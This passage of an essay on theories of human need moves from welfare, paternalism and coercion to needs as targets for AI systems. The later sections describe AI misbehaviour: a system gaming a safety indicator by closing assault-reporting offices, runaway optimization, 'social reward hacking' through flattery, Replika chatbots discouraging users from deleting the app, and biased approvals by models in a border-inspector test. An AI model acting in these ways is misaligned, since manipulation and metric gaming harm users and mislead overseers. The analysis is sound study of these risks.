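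The threshold matters too. If the agency decides that 75 is enough, B meets every need, while A leaves two unmet and C leaves one. All four rules then favor B. (A and B tie on food, but B is better on safety.) Officials who disagree about priorities may therefore agree on an option once they lower the threshold, though people who think 75 is too little will still object.

Doyal and Gough's ban on trading one need against another does not determine which option to choose. It implies that P's food does not make up for her danger under A, and that Q's safety does not make up for her hunger under C. But every option leaves someone short of something. Without comparing different needs, the agency could prefer one option to another only if the first was at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. No option meets this condition against any other. A is better than B for food but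 worse for safety. C is better than B and at least as good as A on every score except Q's food, where it is far worse than A.

Gough writes that a needs-based approach should minimize people's shortfall from the optimum and bring everyone up to the threshold. This rule does not settle the choice either. The shortfall in food is 0 points in A, 30 in B and 80 in C, while the shortfall in safety is 100, 40 and 0. Minimizing the food shortfall favors A, and minimizing the safety shortfall favors C. B has the smallest total shortfall, but to choose it on that basis Gough would have to add food to safety, and he insists that needs are not additive.

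Doyal and Gough could try to compare intermediate needs by their effects on the basic ones. This would work reasonably well for food and housing, which both mainly promote physical health. But they say physical security mainly promotes autonomy, so the agency would still have to compare P's autonomy with Q's health. They also argue that rights to basic need satisfaction should have equal priority, and reject the philosopher John Rawls's "lexical" ordering, in which a government must satisfy one principle before it considers the next. Equal priority counts against always putting food first, but the agency cannot use it to decide which right to leave partly unmet.

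Other philosophers have put needs as a whole ahead of other claims. Rawls later suggested that a principle requiring governments to meet basic needs might come before even his principle of equal liberties. Clark Wolf argues that meeting basic needs should be the first priority of justice, and that present wants should not override future needs. Under his rule, a generation could not enjoy luxuries that would later leave people without safe homes or water. The rule does not help with P and Q, because both have unmet needs.

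A compromise would be to guarantee everyone a minimum and then aim for the best average. Gough mentions experiments in which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had participants discuss principles for distributing income. In the end, 78 percent supported a principle with a guaranteed floor, and only 1 percent supported Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequality only if it benefits the worst off. If the agency applied a floor of 50 to every score, only B would qualify, and no option would meet a floor of 80. The experiments are evidence that many people accept a floor for income, but they do not settle how high a floor for food or safety should be.

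### Needs that could absorb any budget

The agency's choice is harder if some needs cannot be met by spending more money. *Energy Poverty as a Structural Trap* (2026) models a home so inefficient that heat escapes faster than the household can supply it. Beyond a certain point, additional energy is wasted, and the home never reaches the minimum temperature for healthy living, whatever the family's income. Increasing the family's fuel allowance would therefore not make the home warm enough, however much a ministry spent.

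In this case the ministry is paying for the wrong satisfier. The family needs warmth, so the ministry should insulate the house or find them another one. The model also includes homes that a family could heat adequately if it had more money, where a fuel allowance might be enough. Officials should therefore find out why a need is unmet before concluding that it is too expensive to meet.

Serious illness is harder, because there may be no better treatment to switch to. Gasper had this problem in mind when he objected to promising optimal health care. Suppose a ministry can spend a million dollars on one very ill patient, raising her health score from 20 to 21, or on a hundred people with moderate illnesses, raising each of them from 50 to 70. If it always helps the person with the worst score, it will choose the patient, and it will keep spending on her as long as she remains the worst off.

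If the ministry minimizes the total shortfall, it will help the hundred, who would gain 2,000 points between them while the patient would gain one. That seems right in this case. But under the same rule, the ministry would also pass her over if the money could raise her from 20 to 60, because 40 points is still far less than 2,000. Counting unmet needs could be even harsher. With a threshold of 70, raising her to 60 would not reduce the count, while raising one other person from 69 to 70 would.

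Doyal and Gough could limit the patient's claim by measuring her health against her own potential. In the 2013 formulation that Gough quotes, a need is adequately met when "a minimal amount of appropriate resources" optimizes what each individual can do. If the patient's best possible score is 21, she is already close to her optimum at 20. This would stop her care from absorbing the whole budget, but it would also make her shortfall smaller than that of an otherwise healthy man with a bad knee. The formulation does not specify which resources are appropriate, so the ministry cannot use it to decide how much to spend on raising her score by that last point.

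The ministry could instead give extra weight to people who are very badly off, without giving them absolute priority. If it counted each point she gained ten times, a one-point gain would count as 10, still less than the hundred people's 2,000. But if treatment could raise her score by 40 points, her gain would count as 400, and the ministry would treat her before fifteen people who could each gain 20 points, or 300 in all. With a weight of five, her gain would count as only 200, and the fifteen would come first. Doctors can estimate how much each patient would gain, but they have no medical reason to choose ten over five.

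## Who decides what people need

Someone has to decide whether the sickest patient's gains should count five times or ten, and the same office will often decide the list of needs, the threshold for meeting them and how to measure them. Theories of need make this power especially worrying because they accept that people can be wrong about what they need. A doctor has to tell the woman with undiagnosed diabetes that she needs insulin. An official who feels as sure as the doctor may tell people what they need in housing, work and family life. Critics have long suspected theories of need of encouraging paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

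### Goods that are "due to the state"

In *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), the Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus described what happens when one organization takes over nearly every decision about need. They argued that Soviet planners issued binding orders that fixed what factories and farms would do for years ahead, rather than forecasting what people would need and preparing for several possibilities. Without a free market, planners could not learn from sales what people wanted, so they put resources into goods nobody wanted. Managers kept the economy running by hoarding supplies and trading them with one another, sometimes illegally.

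A flat, heating, clothes and theater tickets were all "due to the state." People received them as favors the state could withdraw, not as rights. The state presented itself as a stern but generous father and required gratitude. The Communist Party demanded "positive consent at every minute and in all matters" as well as obedience. Officials could not find out what people needed by asking whether they were satisfied, because a tenant who might lose her flat for complaining would say it was warm even if it was cold.

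In *Needs Under Dictatorship*, a 1984 review of the book, Walford accepts its facts but thinks it absurd to suppose that a small party leadership overpowered hundreds of millions of people. He thinks most Soviet citizens accepted the system because they attended to their own affairs and took little interest in politics. Desperate people may even ask for a paternalist state. Fehér (1982), in *Paternalism as a mode of legitimation in Soviet-type societies*, gives the example of the sans-culottes, the radical working people of Paris, who demanded a terroristic, paternalist authority in 1793 and 1794 because they needed bread. That authority then killed many people, including some of the sans-culottes.

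The Soviet system would fail by the standard of Doyal and Gough's theory, since it denied people political freedom and often physical security. But the party could have adopted their list of needs and kept all its power, because a list of needs does not limit the power of whoever applies it. Soviet citizens were at the planners' mercy because they could not buy elsewhere, complain safely or claim anything as a right.

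The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel thought a socialist economy could ask people what they needed. Nove, in *Markets and Socialism*, found this astonishing. People's answers would not show how strongly they wanted each thing, as their willingness to pay does, however imperfectly. Their requests would add up to more than the economy could supply, and few people would ask for the cheaper cuts of meat. Nove also asked what someone could do if she did not get what she had asked for. His point about intensity matters less for needs than for wants, because a nurse can weigh a child without knowing what the parents would pay for food. But people require a remedy for unmet needs just as much as for unmet wants.

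### Fraser on the struggle to interpret needs

A government that lets people complain may still have decided in advance what they need. In *Fortunes of Feminism*, Fraser uses the example of homelessness. Hardly anyone denies that homeless people need shelter to live, but people disagree about whether that means a bed in a hostel or a permanent home. If it means a permanent home, they may disagree about whether someone also needs a rent subsidy, a job, or day care so that she can keep the job. Fraser calls the general claim "thin" and the more specific ones "thick." She criticizes Braybrooke for claiming that we can use a thin concept of need to help settle policy without entering the dispute over thick ones.

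A program can also contain an interpretation of need that nobody has had to defend. In *Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation*, Fraser (1987) examined the American welfare system of the time. Unemployment insurance treated claimants as individual workers with rights, and 38 percent of them were women. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families, treated a household without a male earner as a failed family and involved more intrusive checks. Women headed more than 81 percent of the households that received it. Both programs assumed that husbands earned the money and wives kept house, although fewer than 15 percent of American families fitted that description.

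Fraser uses shelters for battered women to show how one need went from a private trouble to a public service. Until the 1970s, most Americans treated a man's violence toward his wife as a domestic matter or a joke. Feminists gave it a name from criminal law, "battery," and argued that it was a political problem. They said that to be free of a violent man, a woman needed a temporary refuge, a job that could support a family, day care and a home she could afford. They opened shelters with no clear line between staff and residents, and many of the counselors had suffered violence themselves.

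Some local governments then began to fund the shelters, which Fraser counts as a significant victory. The money came with accounting rules and professional requirements. Social workers, many of whom had never been battered, increasingly replaced the earlier counselors. They tended to treat residents as clients with psychological problems, and concern with low self-esteem replaced the demand for jobs and housing. Professional staff may well have helped many of these women. But the earlier demand faded largely because different people were now running the shelters, so its fading doesn't show that the women had been wrong about what they needed.

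Fraser (1989), in *The Struggle over Needs*, argues that some interpretations of needs are better than others, even if groups always interpret needs in their own interest. She proposes judging an interpretation by whether people reached it through a democratic, equal and fair process, and by whether adopting it would put some groups at a disadvantage. She does not think anyone can test an interpretation by comparing it with the need as it really is.

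Fraser's tests are useful, but they depend on a standard she does not supply. If a town meeting decided, after a fair debate, that diabetics do not need insulin, she could object that the decision disadvantages diabetics, but only because going without insulin harms them, whatever the meeting thinks. *On Nancy Fraser's “Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation”* (2020) makes the related criticism that Fraser leaves needs without a foundation. Doyal and Gough's account of serious harm could provide one.

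Fraser also wants governments to turn justified claims of need into social rights, because she thinks paternalism arises when officials separate needs from rights. This would help with the problem that Fehér, Heller and Márkus described, since a tenant with a legal right to heating can sue the housing office without first showing gratitude.

### Joining experts and the people concerned

Doyal and Gough deny that their theory is paternalist, because it gives ordinary people a part in working out their own needs. Natural and social scientists supply what Gough calls codified knowledge, such as how much protein a child requires. Those people supply knowledge from experience, such as whether the clinic is open when they finish work. Doyal and Gough want both kinds to inform research and policy, and suggest focus groups as one way to combine them.

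Doyal and Gough take their rules for this debate from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants should have the best available understanding of the technical issues and the skills to reason about them and communicate. The discussion should also be as democratic as possible. Habermas holds that the most rational solution will be the one that wins the widest agreement among people who meet these standards. Doyal and Gough add that participants may compromise on how to meet needs, but not on the general character of basic needs and rights. For example, a village could choose between a well and a pipeline, but it could not decide that women do not need clean water.

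Fraser reports Habermas's argument that welfare bureaucracies and therapists can take away people's capacity to interpret their own needs. Yet his own conditions for debate give experts an advantage. If people need the best technical understanding before their agreement counts, a hospital could dismiss patients' objections by saying that the patients do not know enough medicine. Officials could avoid this by treating the condition as a duty to inform people rather than a test people must pass before being heard.

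Gough conceded in 2003 that exactly how to reconcile the two kinds of knowledge "remains to be tackled." He thought it especially difficult in a world of great inequality and lasting cultural conflict. This is a serious gap, because a doctor and a patient need a rule for combining their knowledge only when they disagree, and Doyal and Gough do not say whose view should prevail in that case.

### A program for pregnant teenagers

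Fraser describes a disagreement of this kind, taken from research by the sociologist Prudence Rains. In the late 1960s Rains studied young Black women at a municipal center that offered pregnant teenagers prenatal care, schooling and counseling. The counseling was based on the idea that a pregnancy had deep emotional causes, which the young woman should explore. The young women disliked the questions. They thought only close friends should ask such things, and that anyone who asked should be willing to answer too. When the social worker asked one of them how she had become pregnant, she replied, "Shouldn't you know?" The women used the health services and ignored or mocked the therapy.

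The counseling clearly failed Habermas's democratic condition, because the social worker asked the questions and would not say what she thought. A fairer discussion could have settled part of the dispute, since whether therapy prevents further unplanned pregnancies is a factual question. Researchers could investigate it by comparing young women who received therapy with others who did not. Rains also studied white teenagers at a private home, most of whom accepted the psychiatric account of their pregnancies. They said they would not need contraceptives when they started dating again. Rains's findings do not show that these teenagers became pregnant again, but the teenagers believed their new insight could replace safe birth control, which is one of Doyal and Gough's eleven intermediate needs.

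The young women at the municipal center could have been wrong about other things. High blood pressure in pregnancy can be dangerous before it causes any symptoms, so a patient who skipped the check because she felt well would be making a mistake she could not detect from how she felt. It seems reasonable to defer to experts about what damages the body, and to clients about what a service is like to use, including the time it takes and any loss of dignity. That rule is more definite than anything in Doyal and Gough's account, though it leaves borderline cases such as depression, which can affect how a person judges the help she is offered.

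The center could respect both sides by making the counseling optional and giving everyone prenatal care. This compromise becomes harder if the center can afford a counselor or a childminder but not both. The young women would probably choose the childminder, who would let them stay in school after giving birth. Under the rule just described, their choice should stand unless the counselor can produce evidence that therapy prevents a serious harm. Habermas's conditions would require everyone to keep talking until they agreed, and some of the women would give birth before then.

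### The basic needs approach of 1976

The same dispute arose on a larger scale when governments tried to organize development around needs. In June 1976 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, held a World Employment Conference in Geneva. The conference called on countries to make meeting basic needs a priority in their development plans. Its targets included adequate food, shelter and clothing for each family, along with some household equipment and furniture. They also included community services such as safe drinking water, sanitation, public transport, health care and education. The ILO hoped countries could meet these needs by 2000.

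The conference held that basic needs differ between countries and change over time, so it left each government to set the quantities instead of setting one threshold for everyone. The delegates, who represented governments, employers and trade unions, agreed that people should take part in decisions through organizations of their own choice, but they could not force a government to listen. Landless laborers and street traders, who had the most at stake, often had no union to represent them.

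The approach lost favor in the early 1980s for several reasons. Governments in poor countries suspected that rich countries were offering wells and clinics instead of fairer terms of trade, and might use the targets as an excuse to interfere. After the debt crisis of 1982, lenders pressed indebted countries to cut spending and open their markets. Critics also complained that programs had become a way to deliver a standard bundle of goods.

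The complaint about goods bears on whether the targets were right, but debt and diplomatic suspicion have little to do with it. Like the bread in Sen's example, a bus service does different things for different people. It may take one man to work but be useless to a neighbor whose wheelchair will not fit through the door. An official who counts buses will record that both men have transport. Doyal and Gough avoid this mistake in principle, because they treat goods only as satisfiers.

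### Fasting and starving

Sen and Nussbaum distinguish capabilities from functionings. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A woman who fasts for religious reasons and a woman who starves in a famine may eat equally little, so neither is well nourished, but only the fasting woman has the capability to be, because she could choose to eat.

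Nussbaum holds that adults may leave their capabilities unused, so a government following her rule would make sure that a fasting woman can get food, without making her eat it. Gough grants that he and Doyal underplayed this distinction between having a capability and using it, and that it would help to "diminish lingering charges of paternalism." A theorist who draws it can say that everyone needs access to health care and still respect a patient who refuses an operation.

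The distinction is harder to use when an official cannot tell which of the two women she is looking at. Weight and blood tests measure only functioning, so she would also have to ask about income, prices and whether someone else in the household controls the food. Even with those answers, it is doubtful whether a man with severe anorexia has the capability to be well nourished, because he may have a full refrigerator and be unable to make himself eat.

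Some services also leave individuals little choice. If a city chlorinates its water, residents who object have to drink it too, unless they buy their own. Someone still has to decide which capabilities to fund. The pregnant teenagers could ignore the therapy, but they could not have the social worker's salary spent on child care instead.

Young children are the clearest exception. A three-year-old who refuses a vaccine does not understand what she is refusing, and a seven-year-old who never goes to school will not be able to read at twenty. Gough accepts that children may need enforced protection, such as compulsory education. The compulsion is justified by the range of choices the child will have later, so it should weaken as she becomes able to judge for herself. The pregnant teenagers were already old enough to have a say in their care.

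This exception can also be abused, as it was in Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children. A standard based on later choices would count against those schools, since a child who has lost her language and family has fewer ways of living open to her. It would also help if someone outside the school, such as a parent or a judge, could challenge the officials' judgment.

### When a need could justify coercion

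Making a child go to school is coercion for her own good. Governments more often coerce people to protect others, and liberals usually justify this by John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi accept that preventing harm to others is a reason for coercion, though other reasons may outweigh it. But they deny that it is the only reason for coercion.

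The principle is of little use without a definition of harm, which McLeod and colleagues base on need. Someone harms a person by causing or prolonging damage to her that reduces her power to meet her needs or prevents her from developing it. Causing or prolonging a change in her surroundings that interferes with using or developing that power is also harm. For people, the definition also covers interference with the abilities to make judgments about justice and to form a conception of the good, which Rawls considered essential to citizenship. A man who blocks an ambulance harms the patient waiting for it, even if he did not cause her illness, because he prolongs her condition.

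On this account, merely offending someone does not harm her. A believer who sees a cartoon mocking her religion may be furious, but she can still meet her needs and form her own view of the good. She is offended because she already has such a view. McLeod and colleagues conclude that the harm principle gives the state no reason to ban the cartoon. This usefully limits theories of need, because otherwise a group could demand censorship by claiming that it needed respect.

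The limit is less clear when words have lasting effects. Suppose neighbors insult a man's faith every day until he becomes depressed and stops leaving his house. He is now less able to meet his needs, which fits the definition of harm. But McLeod and colleagues also say that harm cannot result from something "filtered through" the victim's conception of the good, and the insults hurt him partly because of his faith. The sensible response is to count the depression, but not the offense, as a harm, though courts would then have to judge how much of his condition the neighbors caused.

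Failing to help someone is also different from harming her. A rich man who gives nothing to a hungry stranger may not have caused her hunger, so the harm principle alone would not justify taxing him to feed her. McLeod and colleagues note that liberals usually defend such taxes on grounds of social justice or the benefits the taxes provide. A government that taxes people to meet needs therefore has to defend a duty to help, such as the one Doyal and Gough tried to derive from membership of a society.

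A need does not by itself justify forcing help on the person who has it. McLeod and colleagues point out that a hunger striker cannot give up her need for food by refusing it, so a prison doctor may be right that she needs to eat. If her strike endangers nobody else, preventing harm to others gives the doctor no reason to force-feed her, though McLeod and colleagues do not rule out other reasons. Nussbaum's distinction supports leaving the choice to her if she understands the danger. The doctor should make sure that she understands it and that she can have food whenever she wants it.

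## Needs as targets for AI systems

A prison doctor can talk to a hunger striker before deciding what to do about her need for food. An AI system that allocates food parcels may handle thousands of cases a day without anyone looking at most of them, so its developers have to settle much more in advance. Several researchers give good reasons for building such systems around human needs, but they say much less about how to do it.

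### Proposals from 2022 and 2023

In *Needs and Artificial Intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) call for "needs-aware" AI. They complain that companies choose what to build based on commercial success, so when an AI system meets a need, it often does so as a by-product. They define a need as something necessary for the well-being or functioning of a person, an organization or a society. Like Doyal and Gough, they separate needs from satisfiers.

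Human and Watkins suggest that developers could build knowledge of needs into a system, learn about needs while designing it with other people, or use AI to study how people meet their needs. They warn that an observer's conclusions may differ from the person's own. A system that tracked a man's phone might infer from his visits to a bar every evening that he has plenty of company, when in fact he drinks alone.

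In a short companion piece, *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) also warn about power. A medical system that decides what a patient needs, and in what order, has much more power than one that only offers her options. They list open questions, including what needs are, how to prioritize and measure them, and how to tell when someone has met one. These cover most of what has to be settled to specify a determinate target. Watkins and Human say they are not proposing answers, and they doubt that a single definition of need is desirable. But a hospital that installs a system to sort patients has to choose one definition, even if researchers can work with several.

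Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, or what they ought to do. In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) argue that researchers have not said clearly enough what systems should align with. They propose five values that humanity must pursue to go on existing: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth.

Hou and Green defend the list by imagining that people valued the opposite of one of its five items. They conclude that valuing extinction, for example, is absurd because if people achieved it, nobody would be left to value anything. But this shows only that the value would disappear along with the people who held it. The members of a club can vote to dissolve it without contradicting themselves, even though the club will never vote again. Someone who believes that human life contains too much suffering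 could likewise want the present generation to be the last. Most people would reject that view, but they would need a moral argument against it.

Hou and Green apply their five values to groups, which creates a more practical problem. They point out that not everyone has to have children and that people may die in war to protect others. Humanity has survived many famines, so a system could protect the species while leaving a particular family without food. These values are closer to Doyal and Gough's preconditions for a society, such as production and reproduction, than to their list of what each person needs.

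Hou and Green expect organizations to turn the five values into intermediate principles and then into rules for specific situations, rather than train a model on the values directly. For example, developers often train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hou and Green would define "harmless" as not threatening any of the five values. They put survival before flourishing, but they do not explain how to resolve other conflicts, such as when a teenager asks a chatbot whether to leave school to support her family. They acknowledge that societies will interpret the values differently, and leave open whether one system can be aligned with people whose views conflict.

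### Newer proposals and developers' own targets

*Toward Needs-Conscious Design* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2025) studied AI tools that help people communicate with one another. Participants described an "Empathy Fog," in which people cannot tell how much attention and effort someone else has put into an exchange. A warm letter of condolence may comfort a widow less once she suspects that her friend spent ten seconds on it. A developer who judged the tool only by the warmth of the letters would miss this effect.

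*On the relevance of Maslow's need theory* (2025) proposes the hierarchy of needs as a guide for creating and governing AI systems. Developers who follow it will face the same difficulty as governments, because Maslow's order describes what deprived people want, not what anyone should supply first.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to go beyond preventing harm and support human flourishing, which in their account includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. They think alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, leaving a wide range of behavior that is "not-unsafe" but does people little good. To avoid paternalism, they want users and communities to decide what flourishing means. This answers the question of who should decide, but leaves each user to work out which needs count and how much of each is enough.

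Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they also describe what developers do at present. Developers publish model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and train models to have traits such as curiosity and honesty. They also train models on people's rankings of different responses, so that the models give more of the kind people prefer. Laukkonen and colleagues judge that specifications and similar methods could promote virtues but currently lean toward safety constraints. On this description, developers aim at a mixture of preferences, good conduct and harm prevention, which they can do without deciding which human needs count or how much is enough.

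Developers' terms are not a reliable guide to their targets either. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, found that researchers used "values," "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. "Needs" can cause the same confusion, since a company that promises to meet its users' needs may mean only that its chatbot will do what they ask.

### Language models as border guards

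Even if a developer never sets priorities among needs, a language model may favor some over others when it makes decisions. *PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having six models play an immigration inspector in a fictional country. Applicants with incomplete papers gave reasons for entry designed to match Alderfer's existence, relatedness and growth needs. One applicant was fleeing a drought, another hoped to find a lost mentor, and a third had an invitation to present software at a technology summit. The instructions allowed the inspector to make very few exceptions and warned of severe consequences for anyone caught making one.

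The models first judged 300 stories one at a time, 100 for each kind of need. The table shows how many applicants they approved.

| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |

Every model that admitted anyone approved more growth stories than relatedness stories, the reverse of Alderfer's order. This may have little to do with needs, because a programmer or scientist could also be useful to the country she wants to enter. Myung and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 as reversing the whole order, but the model refused to answer 13 of the existence stories and only three of the others. Among the stories it answered, its approval rates were nearly equal: 95 percent for existence, 93 percent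 for relatedness and 97 percent for growth.

In a second test, the models had to admit one of three applicants, each with a different kind of need. GPT-4o-mini, Claude and Qwen3 favored existence needs, while Gemini and the two Llama models spread their choices more evenly. Claude had turned everyone away in the first test, so it showed a clear priority only when it had to choose. Llama 4 had approved 83 people with existence needs and only 11 with relatedness needs in the first test, but its choices were more balanced when the applicants competed.

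The researchers also added a line stating the applicant's gender, race or religion to each story. Llama 4's approvals fell most for Black, Asian and Hindu applicants, although their needs had not changed. A government that used such a model to assess need could therefore discriminate without intending to.

### Predicting what people want

Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MOTIVEBENCH*, tested whether models can reason about human motives. They wrote 200 scenarios, partly from Amazon reviews and blog posts, and sorted them by Maslow's five levels. Each scenario had three multiple-choice questions about why a character had done something, what the character would do next, or both. GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models, at 80.89 percent.

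The ten models whose results the researchers broke down by level averaged 79 percent on physiological needs, 77 percent on safety, 68 percent on love and belonging, 70 percent on esteem and 77 percent on self-actualization. Yong and colleagues suggest that models score lower on love and belonging because people often leave such feelings unstated in their writing. The researchers chose a mix of easy and hard questions based on how well strong models answered them, so the scores are not an absolute measure of understanding.

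The correct answers are the ones most people would choose. In one scenario, a country musician has been visiting barbecue restaurants and learning to cook with their owners. A real musician might then write a ballad about her experiences or organize a concert to raise money for local causes. GPT-4o predicted the concert, but the human consensus was the ballad.

Predicting a motive is also different from knowing what someone needs. A skilled con artist could answer these questions very well, because he has to know what lonely people long for. Biro (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, investigates whether giving language models a Maslow-based profile of a person's needs helps them predict actions that fit the person's values. Even if it does, that would not show that help should be distributed in Maslow's order.

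The same is true of the border test. A model's ranking may come from opinions in its training text, from how its developer trained it, or from the wording of the instructions. A model that imitates people's views about which needs are urgent adds no evidence that those views are right. The models also disagree with one another, so an official could pick the one that shares her priorities. Tests like these are more useful once a government has chosen its priorities and can check whether a model follows them. It would have to repeat the test for each new model, including those that have appeared since 2025.

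### A cap on each need

A developer could instead write the target as a mathematical objective. Suppose a system buys food and safety for a town. Each point of food costs 1 and each point of safety costs 2. The threshold for each is 100 points, and the budget is 300. Let F be the points of food and S the points of safety. If the system maximizes the total,

F + S, subject to F + 2S ≤ 300,

it will buy 300 points of food and no safety, because a unit of money buys a whole point of food but only half a point of safety. The town gets three times the food it needs and has no protection at all.

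Gough's claim that needs, unlike wants, have a limit suggests a remedy. The developer can cap each need at its threshold, so that anything above 100 adds nothing to the score:

min(F, 100) + min(S, 100).

The system now stops buying food at 100 points, which leaves 200 of its budget for safety. That is enough for 100 points of safety, so the same budget now meets both needs.

The cap works less well when money is short. With a budget of 200, the system still buys 100 points of food first, because food is cheaper, and can then afford only 50 points of safety. With a budget of 100, it buys no safety, which could leave a town without protection. Below the thresholds, the capped objective is the same as the original one, so the system always buys the cheaper need first.

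The developer could make large shortfalls count for more, for instance by squaring each shortfall before adding them. With a budget of 200, the system would then buy 80 points of food and 60 of safety. Many people would find this fairer, but it gives up 20 points of food for 10 of safety, and someone has to justify that priority.

A suitable objective also does not guarantee suitable behavior. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on tasks that include keeping a quantity near a target, where too much is as bad as too little, and balancing several objectives over time. It reports systematic failures that resemble runaway optimization, in which a model pursues one objective at the expense of the others. A language model that runs the town's budget could therefore keep buying food past 100 points even though its instructions say to stop.

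### Where the cap fails

The system cannot observe safety directly, so it has to use an indicator, such as the number of assaults people report. Suppose it could raise reported safety by one point for 0.5 by closing the offices where people report assaults. With a budget of 200, it would buy 100 points of food, spend 50 on closing offices and record both needs as fully met, although nobody would be any safer. A budget of 300 would be enough to provide real safety, but the system would get the same score by closing the offices. The cap removes the incentive to push an indicator beyond 100, but not the incentive to reach 100 by manipulating it. Independent inspectors could help if the system cannot influence what they see.

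Uncertainty creates a different problem. Suppose the town has enough food, but there is a 10 percent chance that the supply will fail and leave it with none. Each reserve store halves that chance. The first store raises the expected score for food by 5 points, the second by 2.5, and the tenth by only about 0.01. If the system has met both thresholds and nothing else counts, even that small gain is enough to keep it building stores for as long as it has money. It could also keep adding sensors to check that the stores are full.

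The developer could tell the system to stop once it is 99 percent sure of success, which would take four stores. This rule limits the effort, but the developer has to justify the 99 percent threshold. The rule also lets the system choose any plan that reaches the threshold, including one that takes a neighboring town's grain.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one objective while requiring the others only to reach an acceptable level. For example, a chatbot might give the most helpful answer that is harmless enough. The method works while the model is producing its response, so it requires no retraining. But the main objective has no cap, and the paper leaves open whether the method reduces the harm from pursuing a flawed measure too far.

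The capped objective also gives no guidance once everyone has enough. If the town's budget rises to 600, the system can meet both needs with half of it, and it would get the same score whether it spent the rest on a concert hall or wasted it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) makes the same point about rules that aim only to meet basic needs, including those of Doyal and Gough. A developer could add less basic needs, but she would then have to choose among controversial ideas of a good life. It seems better to let the residents decide how to spend the other 300, which means relying on their preferences again.

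### A system that supplies everything

Suppose an AI assistant orders a family's food, manages their money, books their medical appointments and does the children's homework. The family is healthy and safe. But after ten years, the parents may be unable to plan a budget or tell when the assistant has made a bad decision, and the children may never have learned to work through a problem. In Doyal and Gough's theory, this family would have an unmet need for autonomy.

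Relying on something does not by itself reduce a person's autonomy. City dwellers rely on waterworks that few of them could run, and this gives them more time for other things. The family's reliance becomes a problem when they can no longer judge the help, refuse it or get it elsewhere.

An AI assistant also differs from a waterworks because it can change what its users want. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses the three needs in self-determination theory to examine this danger. It describes "social reward hacking," in which a system uses social cues like flattery to shape users' preferences or perceptions in ways that bring it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm users' well-being. The paper also mentions that Replika's companion chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting the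 app.

Kirk and colleagues set out a conflict for each need. Doing a task for someone may satisfy her now but leave her less competent later. Good advice can help a person make decisions, but it may also make it hard to tell which choices are her own. An AI companion may relieve loneliness, or it may make ordinary friendships seem too much trouble. Other people sometimes disagree with us and get tired of listening, and someone who spends most evenings with a companion that never does either may lose the habit of compromise.

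There is still little evidence that this is happening. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2025 that much of what researchers know about how people interact with computers comes from single sessions, and that there was surprisingly little empirical research on how AI influences preferences. Some users describe addiction, or grief when a company closes a companion service, while others say their companions make them less lonely. Yong and colleagues cite research in which Replika reduced suicidal thoughts for 3 percent of users. A better test of autonomy would be to randomly assign some people to use an assistant for several months, then compare what they and a control group could do without one.

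Researchers would also have to decide whether to measure how autonomous people feel or how much control they have. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that the needs in self-determination theory do not protect people's real power over their lives. Enslaved people can feel close to one another, take pride in forced work and feel some autonomy in choosing among their few options. A system that aimed for high scores on an autonomy questionnaire could therefore succeed while taking over every important decision. To detect this, an auditor would have to check whether people can overrule the system and manage without it.

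Adding autonomy to the objective helps, but creates another trade-off. Suppose the townspeople start with 100 points of autonomy and lose half a point for every point of food that arrives as ready-made meals. They could run their own kitchen without losing any autonomy, but the food would cost 1.5 per point. With a budget of 300, a system following the original capped objective delivers meals and buys full safety, which leaves autonomy at 50. If the objective also counts autonomy, the system spends 150 on the kitchen and the remaining 150 on 75 points of safety. The total rises from 250 to 275, but safety falls from 100 to 75.

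An easier approach is to change how the system helps. Kirk and colleagues suggest adding friction, so a tutoring program might ask a pupil to attempt a problem before it explains the answer. For adults, this raises the usual worry about paternalism, since someone who wants a tax form filled in may not want to learn tax law. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users choose between a system that only follows instructions and one that helps them toward longer-term goals. This is sensible for adults, as long as they can change their minds later.

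### Preferences or negotiated norms instead

Developers could avoid many of these problems by aiming at what people want. A user knows more about her own life than any developer does, and she can correct a system that misunderstands her. Her preferences also cover the concert hall and everything else above the thresholds. Preferences are easier to collect too, since people express them whenever they choose one response over another.

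*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), drawing on a 2024 critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, sets out three assumptions behind this approach: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that aligning AI models with preference data is a sound way to make them safe. The paper also reports the common criticism that current training methods treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

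Developers could partly answer that criticism by asking more kinds of people, more often. Preferences that the system itself helped to form are harder to deal with. If an assistant has spent a year persuading a woman that she would rather talk to it than to her sister, her preference for its company is poor evidence that the assistant is good for her. Her need for close relationships gives an auditor a separate standard, though applying it would still take judgment.

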